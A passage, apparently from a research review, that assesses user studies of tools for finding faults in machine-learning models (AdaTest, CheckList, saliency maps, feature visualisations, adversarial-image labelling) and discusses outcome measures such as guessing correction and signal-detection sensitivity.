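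In a second experiment, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political comments that a filter would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with live feedback alone. But they always used live feedback alone for five minutes before using AdaTest for ten, so they had already practised on the filter. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

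The best-controlled test of a tool's suggestions is *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), in which 40 people with graduate-level training searched for images that leading vision models got wrong. The tool, AdaVision, retrieves pictures matching a written topic, such as a stop sign in snow, and shows the model's output for each. Its adaptive features then steer the search towards pictures like those that failed and suggest new topics. Each person did one round with the adaptive features and one without, in random order. Both rounds included the picture search and the live model output. People found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive features.

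### A written list of things to test

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They gave 18 people with experience in natural language processing two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six had no guidance, six had a short written list of capabilities to test, such as handling negation or changes over time, and six had the list and software that fills in sentence templates.

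| Average per person | No guidance | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but the overall results were nearly identical when a new person rated the bugs again. Most of the improvement came from the list, which contained no display of the model. Studies of attack visualisations should make the same comparison, since a page of advice on what to try might help people as much as the graphics do.

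The templates multiplied the number of examples per test by about 40, but the number of bugs found rose by only 0.7, too little to distinguish from chance in groups of six. Counting examples instead of bugs would have made the templates look much more effective.

### Why a count of failures can mislead

Suppose two people each spend eight minutes testing a sentiment classifier. One uses a tool that suggests inputs and finds that the classifier labels "I didn't think the soup was very good" as positive. The tool then suggests the same sentence about bread, tea, rice and so on, and the classifier mislabels nine of these variants too. The other works without suggestions and finds four failures: a negated compliment like the one about soup, a sarcastic remark, a sentence whose label changes with the speaker's name, and a misspelt word.

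| | Failures | Failures per minute | Distinct faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| With suggestions | 10 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Without suggestions | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

The person using the tool found ten failures, and the person without it found four. But the ten all involve negated compliments, so they count as one discovery, while the other person's four failures count as four. A developer could probably fix all ten at once by teaching the classifier to handle negated compliments.

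The extra variants have some value, because a single failure might be a fluke. Ten failures among the first twelve variants would mean the classifier has a general problem with negated compliments, while ten among a thousand would mean it hardly has one. Tools like AdaTest show people the inputs most likely to fail, so users may not see how many others passed. To interpret a count of failures, a reader needs to know how many distinct faults it includes and, for each fault, how often new variants fail.

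Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates from the experts' counts, but two sentences with few words in common can still fail for the same reason. In one of their case studies, a bilingual speaker spent 20 minutes looking for English sentences that a system translated into Portuguese with the wrong gender, and found 32 with AdaTest and 4 without it. All 36 were examples of a fault that the researchers had named in advance, so the tool helped show how widely the fault occurred but did not help anyone discover it.

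Comparing failure rates between studies is riskier still. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) gave six practitioners 30 minutes with AdaTest++, which extends AdaTest with editable prompts for requesting particular kinds of suggestion. Participants found 0.83 failures per minute, which Rastogi and colleagues call comparable to the 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest in earlier studies. Those studies used different models and gave people narrower topics, and the AdaTest++ study had no control condition. Some of the failures counted in the AdaTest++ study are also debatable, such as a chatbot naming Radiohead as probably the best band.

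In the AdaTest++ study, participants wrote 20% of the failing inputs themselves in one task and 36% in the other, and software generated the rest. The study had no control condition, so it can't show what participants would have found without the software.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* reports both kinds of count. Its 40 participants each did one round with the adaptive features and one without. Twelve found at least two distinct faults with the features, and only one did without them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004, exact test). The suggestions therefore also helped on the stricter measure, although 28 people who had them found at most one fault in a round of 15 to 20 minutes.

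### Whether people's guesses hold up on new images

People who find several failures usually want to describe what the failures have in common, for instance that the model misses stop signs in snow. Researchers can check such a description because it predicts how the model will do on images nobody has examined yet.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) applied this check to slice discovery algorithms, which sort a model's errors into groups of similar images. Fifteen computer-science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and wrote down where they thought an object detector did badly. For comparison, some groups were random samples of the detector's errors. Participants did not know which method had produced each group.

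The researchers then looked for new images matching each description. They counted a guess as correct if the detector's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 guesses.

| Source of the images | Guesses that were correct | Images that fitted the guess, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
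| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. The two algorithms' groups looked equally coherent, and participants found them equally easy to describe. Participants' guesses were no more accurate when a group looked coherent. They were correct 60% of the time when at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the participant's description, compared with 61% for all guesses about the algorithms' groups. A coherent group can mislead because an algorithm can, for example, pick out the pizza photographs in which a detector missed the broccoli, even if the detector finds broccoli on most other pizzas.

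People also interpreted the same images differently. Three participants saw each group, and for 75% of the algorithms' groups, at least one described something different from the others. This is a problem for the AEVis case studies and usage scenarios in general, where the only result is often one person's interpretation of a display.

Johnson and colleagues did not let participants test their guesses, and one participant wrote that retrieving more images would have shown how good a guess was. AdaVision, by contrast, let users see how the model handled more images on a topic and then reword the topic. A leading classifier failed on 28.5% of new images that matched the users' topics, compared with 1.3% of ordinary photographs of the same objects. When software wrote captions for Domino's groups, the failure rate was only 7% to 9%.

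That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of testing a guess, because AdaVision also let people choose the topics and used a much larger pool of images. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six types of object.

### Auditing an image generator

In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a visual display from the effect of suggestions. Their tool helps people look for bias and other faults in an image generator's output. The display is a tree of the things in the pictures, with bar charts showing, for example, how many of the generated doctors are men. A language model writes the suggestions, which are new prompts and new criteria for judging the images.

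Twenty students and four experts used three versions of the tool to test Stable Diffusion XL, spending 15 minutes on each. Everyone started with a plain version and ended with the full one. In between, half used a version with the tree and half used a version with suggestions. The researchers fixed this order because they feared that people who began with the full tool would judge the simpler versions by what was missing.

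People tried more prompts and criteria when they had suggestions, but they bookmarked fewer charts and images, which the researchers used as a proxy for the number of insights. Huang and colleagues suggest that people spent their time exploring instead of recording. People may also have had less left to find after working on the same topic in the earlier versions. That wouldn't by itself explain why the drop was larger with suggestions than with the tree, since both came second. But with 12 people in each group, this difference could also reflect who was in them.

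Participants rated their own performance higher with the full tool than with the plain one. The reported p-value of 0.04, after correction for multiple comparisons, matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The ratings are also weak evidence of whether the insights were true. The software that labelled the images made mistakes. Many participants noticed, but only about half of those who did tried to fix them, and many ended up trusting wrong labels. A count of insights would have to exclude any based on those labels.

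### Recent interfaces for checking language models

Few controlled studies have compared tools that people use to check language models. *ExCritique* (2026) compares a visual interface for checking AI-written explanations with a simpler one. Participants flagged an average of 2.44 potential issues with the visual interface and 1.69 with the simpler one. Extra searching does not seem to explain the difference, since they looked at a similar number of examples with each (6.25 and 5.56). However, these were only potential issues, and a display that points people towards suspicious patterns could also increase false alarms.

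*PersonaTeaming* (2026) studied 11 professionals who look for harmful outputs from generative models. They worked without the tool for about ten minutes and then had two sessions with increasing amounts of help, so practice and assistance increased together, as in the Vipera study. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people tried 82 times to get harmful output from a language model and succeeded 52 times. This shows people can find such failures in 45 minutes, but the success rate alone does not measure how much an interface contributes. *CLEAR* (2025) presents a tool that summarises a model's errors. Its 12 participants answered survey questions about how useful the tool was and how it compared with their current methods, so the study is closer to the expert interviews described earlier.

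*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) has a stronger design. The researchers planted errors in a language model's solutions to school maths problems and randomly assigned students to one of four ways of displaying the solutions. The analysis covers 125 students, who each reviewed ten solutions. Because the researchers knew where the errors were, they could score every judgement. But the students checked solutions that someone else had chosen and did not have to search for inputs that would make the model fail. To study searching, an experimenter could plant several faults in a language model, give every group the same live access to it, and count how many faults people found with and without the display.

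## Experiments with saliency maps and other visual explanations

Researchers have also tested whether people benefit from displays that involve no attack, mainly saliency maps and example photographs. Several of these experiments are much larger than the studies of interactive attack tools, and more of them have a control condition. Most date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers designed in 2014 or 2015. Saliency maps gave people little reliable help in spotting faulty models or wrong answers, but they helped people predict the output of a model that relied on image backgrounds. Ordinary photographs were often more useful than more elaborate displays.

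### Deciding whether a model is ready to sell

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people from a university mailing list to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. Over 80% had some experience of machine learning. Participants saw four dog photographs at a time, each with the breed the model predicted and a saliency map. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

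The experiment had five conditions. One used a sound model, and another tested that model on dog breeds it had never seen. A third used a model trained on randomly assigned labels, and a fourth used a model whose final layer the researchers had reset to random values. The fifth used a model that had learned to recognise backgrounds instead of dogs, because each breed in its training pictures always appeared against the same background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The researchers tested this model on pictures with those same backgrounds.

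Participants firmly rejected the models with random labels or a reset layer and the model tested on unfamiliar breeds. In these conditions, the display showed the wrong breed name next to a dog. Participants mostly cited the wrong labels as their reason, so they didn't need the maps to reject these models.

The background model is a better test of the maps because its labels would not have revealed its fault. Each background indicated the breed, so the model should have labelled most of its test pictures correctly. The table shows the average ratings for this model and the sound one. All three maps use gradients to score the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and integrated gradients sums it over a series of images that change gradually from black to the full picture.

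| Saliency map | Sound model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People rated the background model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the sound one when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but slightly higher when they saw integrated gradients. Most people who saw the background model said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected.

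Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the predictions. This fits the results for the models with wrong labels well, but it understates the result for the background model. The study had no condition without maps, and people might have become suspicious simply because all the beagles were in the same canyon. But if that were the only reason, the ratings with integrated gradients should have fallen too.

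### Looking for a fault that nobody has described

The follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), included the control condition missing from the earlier study. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told a randomly chosen group that the dog classifiers might rely on an irrelevant signal and told the others nothing.

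Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one of three explanations. One was a SmoothGrad map, and another was TCAV, which measures how strongly the score for a class depends on a concept the user supplies, such as floppy ears. The third was a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median rating for recommending each model, again from 1 to 5.

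| Display | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed people to reject the faulty model, and that among informed people, only those with TCAV rejected it. This is correct if rejection means a rating below the midpoint of 3. But among uninformed people, all three explanations significantly lowered the faulty model's rating compared with predictions alone. Those who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while those with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a 3 and the sound one a 4. The influential training images also lowered the sound model's rating, so they seem to have made people more cautious about both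 models.

The researchers also used software to analyse saliency maps, and the results suggest why people found them hard to use. They pasted a small text tag onto dog pictures and compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, four mapping methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for a model that ignored it. The maps therefore highlighted the tag about equally for both models, and a person who trusted them would have wrongly suspected the second model of relying on the tag too.

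The researchers used a simpler test to establish which models were faulty. They added the signal to images and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% of predictions switched and as sound if fewer than 10% did. Participants in Sun and colleagues' backdoor study could run much the same test by pasting patches onto images, but the people judging these dog classifiers could not.

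*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown faults after all, and proposes a measure for comparing explanation methods. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains a clue, but people may still overlook the clue. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer-science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious, in six sessions each covering two datasets and two kinds of model. Marking concepts is more informative than giving a rating, because an experimenter who knows the planted fault can check whether someone marked the right concept.

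### Checking a model's answers one at a time

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether people can tell if a particular answer is right, which is a separate ability from judging whether a model is generally sound. The test included adversarial examples. They showed 320 members of the public photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score for each. Each person accepted or rejected the label for 30 scored images. About half the participants saw ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest saw photographs of dogs labelled by breed.

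The classifier had labelled a third of the images correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial examples with ε = 16/255, all of which it got wrong. Participants did not know that some of the images were adversarial.

One group saw no explanation beyond the confidence score. Two groups also saw saliency maps. One group's maps were made with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from the network's last convolutional layer. The other's were made with extremal perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that best supports the predicted label. A fourth group saw a map of the most prominent object, made by a separate program that did not use the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class that the classifier represented most similarly to the photograph.

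In the table, the figures for adversarial images follow from the published averages for all images and for unaltered ones, so they are approximate.

| Display | ImageNet, all images (% correct) | ImageNet, adversarial (% correct) | Dogs, all images (% correct) | Dogs, adversarial (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 71 | 61.7 | 68 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 70 | 60.6 | 65 |
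| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 75 | 56.7 | 59 |
| Map of the main object | 72.1 | 72 | 61.7 | 67 |
| Similar training images | 76.1 | 75 | 57.2 | 58 |

Grad-CAM was no more helpful than a map unrelated to the classifier. On ImageNet, people shown similar training images did significantly better than people shown either map. On dog images, people shown similar images or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the similar images often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and that non-experts could not tell the two apart.

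Before each question, all participants, including the "confidence score only" control group, read a definition of the predicted class and saw three random photographs of it. The advantage of similar images on ImageNet therefore came from choosing examples to match the photograph in the question, rather than simply from seeing examples.

The high scores on adversarial images are not evidence that people understood the attack, because anyone who knows enough about birds can reject the label "bee eater" on a picture of a lorikeet. An attack visualisation that shows the original image and its label would make this even easier, without necessarily teaching the user anything about the classifier.

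The researchers also reweighted the results for unaltered images to match how often each kind occurs in the full dataset. After this adjustment, accuracy on ImageNet was 84.8% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap, a much larger gain than the table shows. Most of the full dataset consists of easy images that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence. People with Grad-CAM accepted 98.0% of those labels, compared with 92.2% for people with only the score. How useful a heatmap appears can therefore depend on how many easy, correctly labeled images the test contains.

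Eleven machine-learning researchers did a version of the ImageNet task. The six who saw similar images averaged 76.7% correct, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The difference is in the same direction as the main result, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, used a similar task but did not name the classes, so people could not rely on their knowledge of the labels. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In the main task, participants saw a photograph and four explanations, each for a different class, and picked the explanation for the correct class. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

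With Grad-CAM maps for bird photographs, people picked the correct class 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. When asked instead to pick the class the classifier had predicted, they succeeded 69.2% of the time when it was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. People could thus infer something from the maps about which class the classifier favoured, but almost nothing about whether it was mistaken. When people saw a single prediction with its explanation, they believed 54% to 67% of the wrong bird predictions, depending on the explanation method.

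Kim and colleagues compared these scores with chance because the class names were hidden, so people without an explanation could only have guessed. The comparison is sensible, but it can't show how much a map helps someone who can already see the label.

Two of the methods Kim and colleagues tested classify a bird by comparing parts of it with patches from training images. When the classifier was right, people picked the correct class 54.5% of the time with one method and 33.8% with the other. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the questionnaires hid the models' activation values and did not follow the models' process for classifying an image. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. The scores apply to the simplified displays, but having to simplify the originals is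 itself a problem for the methods.

### Learning to predict a model

The strongest result in favour of saliency maps comes from a forward simulation study. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks and analysed about 240 per task, or 30 per display. Participants saw five images in each of three rounds, with the model's prediction for each image and, in most groups, a saliency map. After each round, they predicted the model's answers for seven new images without a map, so they had to learn a rule they could apply later rather than read the answer off the display.

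One of the study's two control groups saw no maps, and the other saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model. The second control tested whether any overlay helps by making people look more carefully.

One classifier separated huskies from wolves based on whether the background was snow or grass. Another sorted leaves into two plant families, and a third often confused red foxes with kit foxes. For the dogs and the foxes, the researchers made sure half of the model's answers were wrong, so that people could not succeed just by knowing the animals. The table gives accuracy after the last round for the controls and two of the six kinds of saliency map.

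| Display during training | Husky or wolf (%) | Leaves (%) | Foxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

Over the three rounds, three kinds of map were significantly better than no map in the husky task, and three were in the leaf task, but only SmoothGrad was better in both. None of the maps helped in the fox task. The unrelated map was no better than no map in any task, so the gains depended on what the maps showed.

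Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which part of an image affects a model's prediction, but not which property of that part matters. People can recognise the snow behind a husky when a map highlights it, but when a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, they still have to work out what about the ears matters. In the researchers' experiments, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three tasks, but attack visualisations have a similar problem when the perturbation is a pattern that people cannot name.

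### Synthesised images against ordinary photographs

Feature synthesis can show what a network responds to, and so can photographs that produce the same response. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods in InceptionV1, the network that Massif and Bluff display. Participants saw reference images for one of the network's feature maps, which the two tools call neurons. They then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate that feature map.

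In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people found the same advantage for photographs, and experts did no better than other participants. When people saw only one reference image, the scores fell to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

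Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by choosing new photographs with extreme activations. A participant could often succeed by picking the photograph that looked more like the reference images, without knowing which part of it mattered. Photographs may have an advantage as reference images in this task because the answers are photographs too.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) later tested whether people understood what causes a unit to activate. Participants predicted how covering part of an image, such as a dog's head, would change the unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with synthesised images and 60% with no visualisation, a gain of only 8 points, compared with about 30 in the matching task. Simpler visualisations did about as well as the synthesised images. The tasks differ in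 other ways, but people seem to learn much more about what the images that strongly activate a unit look like than about what in those images activates it.

These results matter for Massif, which shows both synthesised images and patches of real photographs for each neuron. Any help Massif gives users might come largely from the patches. Researchers could test this by removing one kind of image at a time.

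*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how well people could interpret units in nine networks and found no benefit from larger models or more training data. The most recent networks appeared harder to interpret than older ones.

However, synthesis methods have improved. *VITAL* (2025) generates images by matching the distribution of a network's features to that of real images. It reports two user studies in which its images were more interpretable as descriptions of given labels or images. But an image can describe a known label well without helping someone predict what a network will do. To overturn the earlier result, the new images would have to match or beat photographs in a scored prediction task like that of Borowski and colleagues.

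### Why the results conflict

The husky study seems to contradict the finding that people miss faults they have not been told about, but the tasks were different. Participants in the husky study could predict the classifier's answers just by noticing that they followed the snow. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to decide whether to recommend a model, and someone can notice an odd pattern without considering it serious enough to reject the model. The husky participants also saw many wrong answers, which gave them evidence of the shortcut even without a map.

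It also matters whether the explained image shows the feature that causes the model's fault. Snow was visible in the husky photographs, as was the canyon behind the beagles, but the saliency maps in the backdoor experiment explained images without the trigger. TCAV has a related limitation, because users will not discover that a model relies on a text tag unless they think to test for it.

The main advantage unique to attack visualisations is that an attack can generate the missing feature, although people may not recognise the result. In the survey by Casper and colleagues, the real photographs that SNAFUE selected worked almost as well for natural objects as the best generated patches, but much less well for planted patches.

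A direct comparison would show one group attack images and another group the real photographs that most strongly activate each class. Both groups would work with the same models and have the same chance to test their ideas. If this account is right, photographs should help people at least as much with shortcuts like snow, which are common in ordinary pictures, while attack images should help more with triggers that the available photographs do not contain.

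## What the outcome measures capture and where they disagree

The experiments described so far used about ten outcome measures, and two measures can give conflicting results for the same people. For example, Arora and colleagues' most successful group flipped far more of a classifier's labels than the control group, but was no better at predicting its labels. The table matches each measure to the three questions set out at the start, which concern attacks in general, what a particular model depends on, and that model's reliability.

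| Measure | Question it bears on | How someone could score well without the relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | Attacks in general | By learning the answers from the text beside the display |
| Naming a trigger | What the model depends on | By ruling out the other options on colour or shape |
| Marking a model faulty or clean | Reliability | By flagging everything, if most of the models are faulty |
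| Predicting outputs | What the model depends on | By giving the true answer, if the model is usually right |
| Success of an attack the participant builds | What the model depends on | By trial and error with live feedback |
| Failures found | Reliability on the kinds of input tried | By collecting variants of one fault |
| Time taken | None by itself | By guessing quickly |
| Ratings of understanding or usability | None directly | By enjoying the tool |
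| Trust | Reliability, if compared with the model's real accuracy | By trusting every model, if the one tested is good |
| Reliance | Reliability, one output at a time | By following every output of a model that is usually right |

Response time is useful mainly alongside accuracy, because a short time alone may only mean that someone is answering without much thought. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study were both faster and more often right with photographs than with synthesised images, so the two measures agreed.

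### Correcting for guesses

A score of 49% is impressive with eight options and worthless with two. The usual correction supposes that a fraction k of people know the answer and that the rest guess evenly among the options, with a probability c of being right. The share of correct answers is then p = k + (1 − k)c, which rearranges to

k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

For the 49% in the trigger survey, c is 1/8, so the formula gives (0.49 − 0.125)/0.875 ≈ 0.42. On this assumption, about 42% of the answers came from people who recognised the trigger.

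The correction also changes the size of differences between groups. In Colin and colleagues' husky task, which had two possible answers, Grad-CAM maps raised accuracy from 62.9% to 84.1%. After correction, the scores rise from 26% to 68%, doubling the gain in points. In the trigger survey, which had eight options, the 17-point advantage of feature-level over pixel-level patches grows only to 19 points, because guessing contributes much less with that many options.

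The assumption that people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options is often wrong. Across all the survey's images, people identified the style triggers 8% of the time, which the formula converts to an impossible −5% because the wrong options drew people away from the right one. Partial knowledge causes the opposite error. Someone who rules out six of the eight options and guesses between the other two will be right half the time, and the formula counts most of those correct answers as full knowledge.

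### Guessing a machine's labels

A dispute between two groups of psychologists shows how much the answer options matter. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. Most pictures in the main experiments were patterns that software had generated from scratch to make AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, label them as familiar objects, such as bagels.

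In the first experiment, people chose between AlexNet's label and one drawn at random from the other pictures' labels. They agreed with AlexNet 74% of the time, and 98% of them did so more often than chance. When all 48 labels were shown, 88% of people still agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify images, even those designed to fool the machines.

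In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often, on average, people agreed with the machine. The last column below corrects their averages for guessing.

| Task | People above chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) | Agreement after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 | 48 |
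| Machine's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 | 23 |
| All 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 | 8 |
| All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 8 |
| Slightly altered digits, nine labels | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 | 6 |

The percentage of people who score above chance is a poor guide to how often they match the machine's labels. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing at random should match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted people with two or more matches as above chance, but they also counted half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have scored above chance by this rule. Among the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments, nobody agreed with the machine on as many as half of the pictures.

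Testing people on more images also raises the share who score above chance, even if each person is only slightly better than guessing. The digit experiment used 100 images. If every participant had a 16% probability of matching the machine on each image, about 89% would score above chance, the same percentage that Zhou and Firestone reported.

Dujmović and colleagues accept that Zhou and Firestone's measure tests whether agreement exceeds chance. Zhou and Firestone preferred it because attention and motivation affect raw accuracy. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how strong the agreement is and where it comes from.

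The first and third rows used the same 48 pictures, so their corrected figures should be about equal if people either knew the machine's label or guessed at random, but they are 48% and 8%. Partial knowledge can produce a gap like this. Suppose someone can dismiss half of the 48 labels as implausible for a given picture but can't choose among the rest. Choosing between the machine's label and one random label, this person would be right about 76% of the time, because the wrong label is often one of those dismissed. Choosing among all 48 labels, the same person would be right about 4% of the time.

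Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the wrong options. People chose among four labels for each of ten pictures. One picture, which the machine classified as a volcano, contains a bright orange curve. In the harder version, the other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also fit the curve. People chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time with options like these and 49.8% of the time with random ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Each version had 100 participants, so chance can't explain the difference.

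The harder options were not neutral either, because the researchers picked them by eye for visible features they shared with the pictures. A determined experimenter could probably push most scores down to chance this way. Zhou and Firestone had used a less subjective alternative, the machine's second choice, and agreement was still 62%. Dujmović and colleagues object that the machine was over 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice might not tempt people.

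The fairest answer options for testing an attack visualisation depend on the viewer's eventual task. Someone who suspects that a sticker has altered a speed-limit sign has only a few plausible answers to consider, while an auditor of an ImageNet classifier has 1,000. The trigger survey used wrong options that resembled the trigger, so its score of 49% is more impressive than it would be with random options.

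### What people are really matching

The two 48-label experiments differed only in the instructions. One group tried to guess the machine's answer, and the other answered "What is this?". Their scores were almost identical. People could evidently do the task by matching pictures to words without knowing how the classifier worked, so their success is weak evidence that they knew what the classifier depended on.

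The choice of answer key can cause the same problem. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), people labelled perturbations shown without the original pictures. An answer counted as right if it matched the original picture's class, and people did much better than chance. This shows that some perturbations contain a recognisable trace of the original object, but not that people can tell which wrong label the attack will produce. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from.

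The choice of images also affects how often people agree with the machine. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used the pictures that a separate group had judged most and least like each of ten categories. Participants agreed with the machine well above chance on the most similar pictures and below chance on the least similar, although the machine's confidence scores were equal for both.

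Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took selection further in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which two attack-resistant classifiers disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers tested matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images generated to make them disagree with another classifier. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers. The informative findings are that no classifier matched people much more often than the others, and that the other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

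That last figure gives a useful upper reference point, which most studies of visual explanations lack. On the same images, 17 other attack-resistant models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. How good a score of 67% looks therefore depends on whether the reader compares it with 50%, 81% or 100%.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, suggests adding a "cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses. His pilot had only five participants. The button also creates a problem, because a cautious person will press it more often than a bold one who sees equally well.

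### Hits, false alarms and bias

Caution affects judgements of whole models as well. When people mark models as faulty or clean, a hit is a faulty model that they flag, and a false alarm is a clean model that they flag. Suppose that two groups each judge a set in which half of the models are faulty:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged (hits) | 90% | 70% |
| Clean models flagged (false alarms) | 50% | 30% |
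| Correct judgements | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| Bias | −0.64 | 0 |

Both groups are right 70% of the time, and both score 40% after correcting for guessing. But group A misses few faults and wrongly judges half of the clean models faulty, while group B makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell faulty models from clean ones from the general readiness to flag a model. It supposes that every model arouses some amount of suspicion and that a person flags those above a personal threshold. Faulty models arouse more suspicion on average, but the two distributions overlap. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

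d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. For group A, d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and for group B, it is 0.52 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.05. A negative bias means people flag models readily. The formulas fail when someone flags every model or none, because z is then infinite. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, uses a standard correction for that case.

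Group A is slightly more sensitive on this measure, but the difference of 0.23 in d′ could easily be noise. Its standard error would be about 0.28 if each group made 100 independent judgements of faulty models and 100 of clean ones. Calculating d′ this way also assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. The difference in bias is much clearer.

Bias matters more when faults are rare. If only one model in 20 is faulty, group A's accuracy falls to 52%, while group B's stays at 70%. Among 1,000 models, group A would find 45 of the 50 faulty ones and wrongly flag 475 clean ones, while group B would find 35 and wrongly flag 285. Group A might still be preferable if missing a backdoor would do serious harm and a second inspection took little effort.

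People may also change their threshold when the share of faults changes. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking identity documents, the share of fakes affected their threshold but had no detectable effect on d′. An experimenter who makes half of the models faulty can't assume that participants would flag models as readily in ordinary use.

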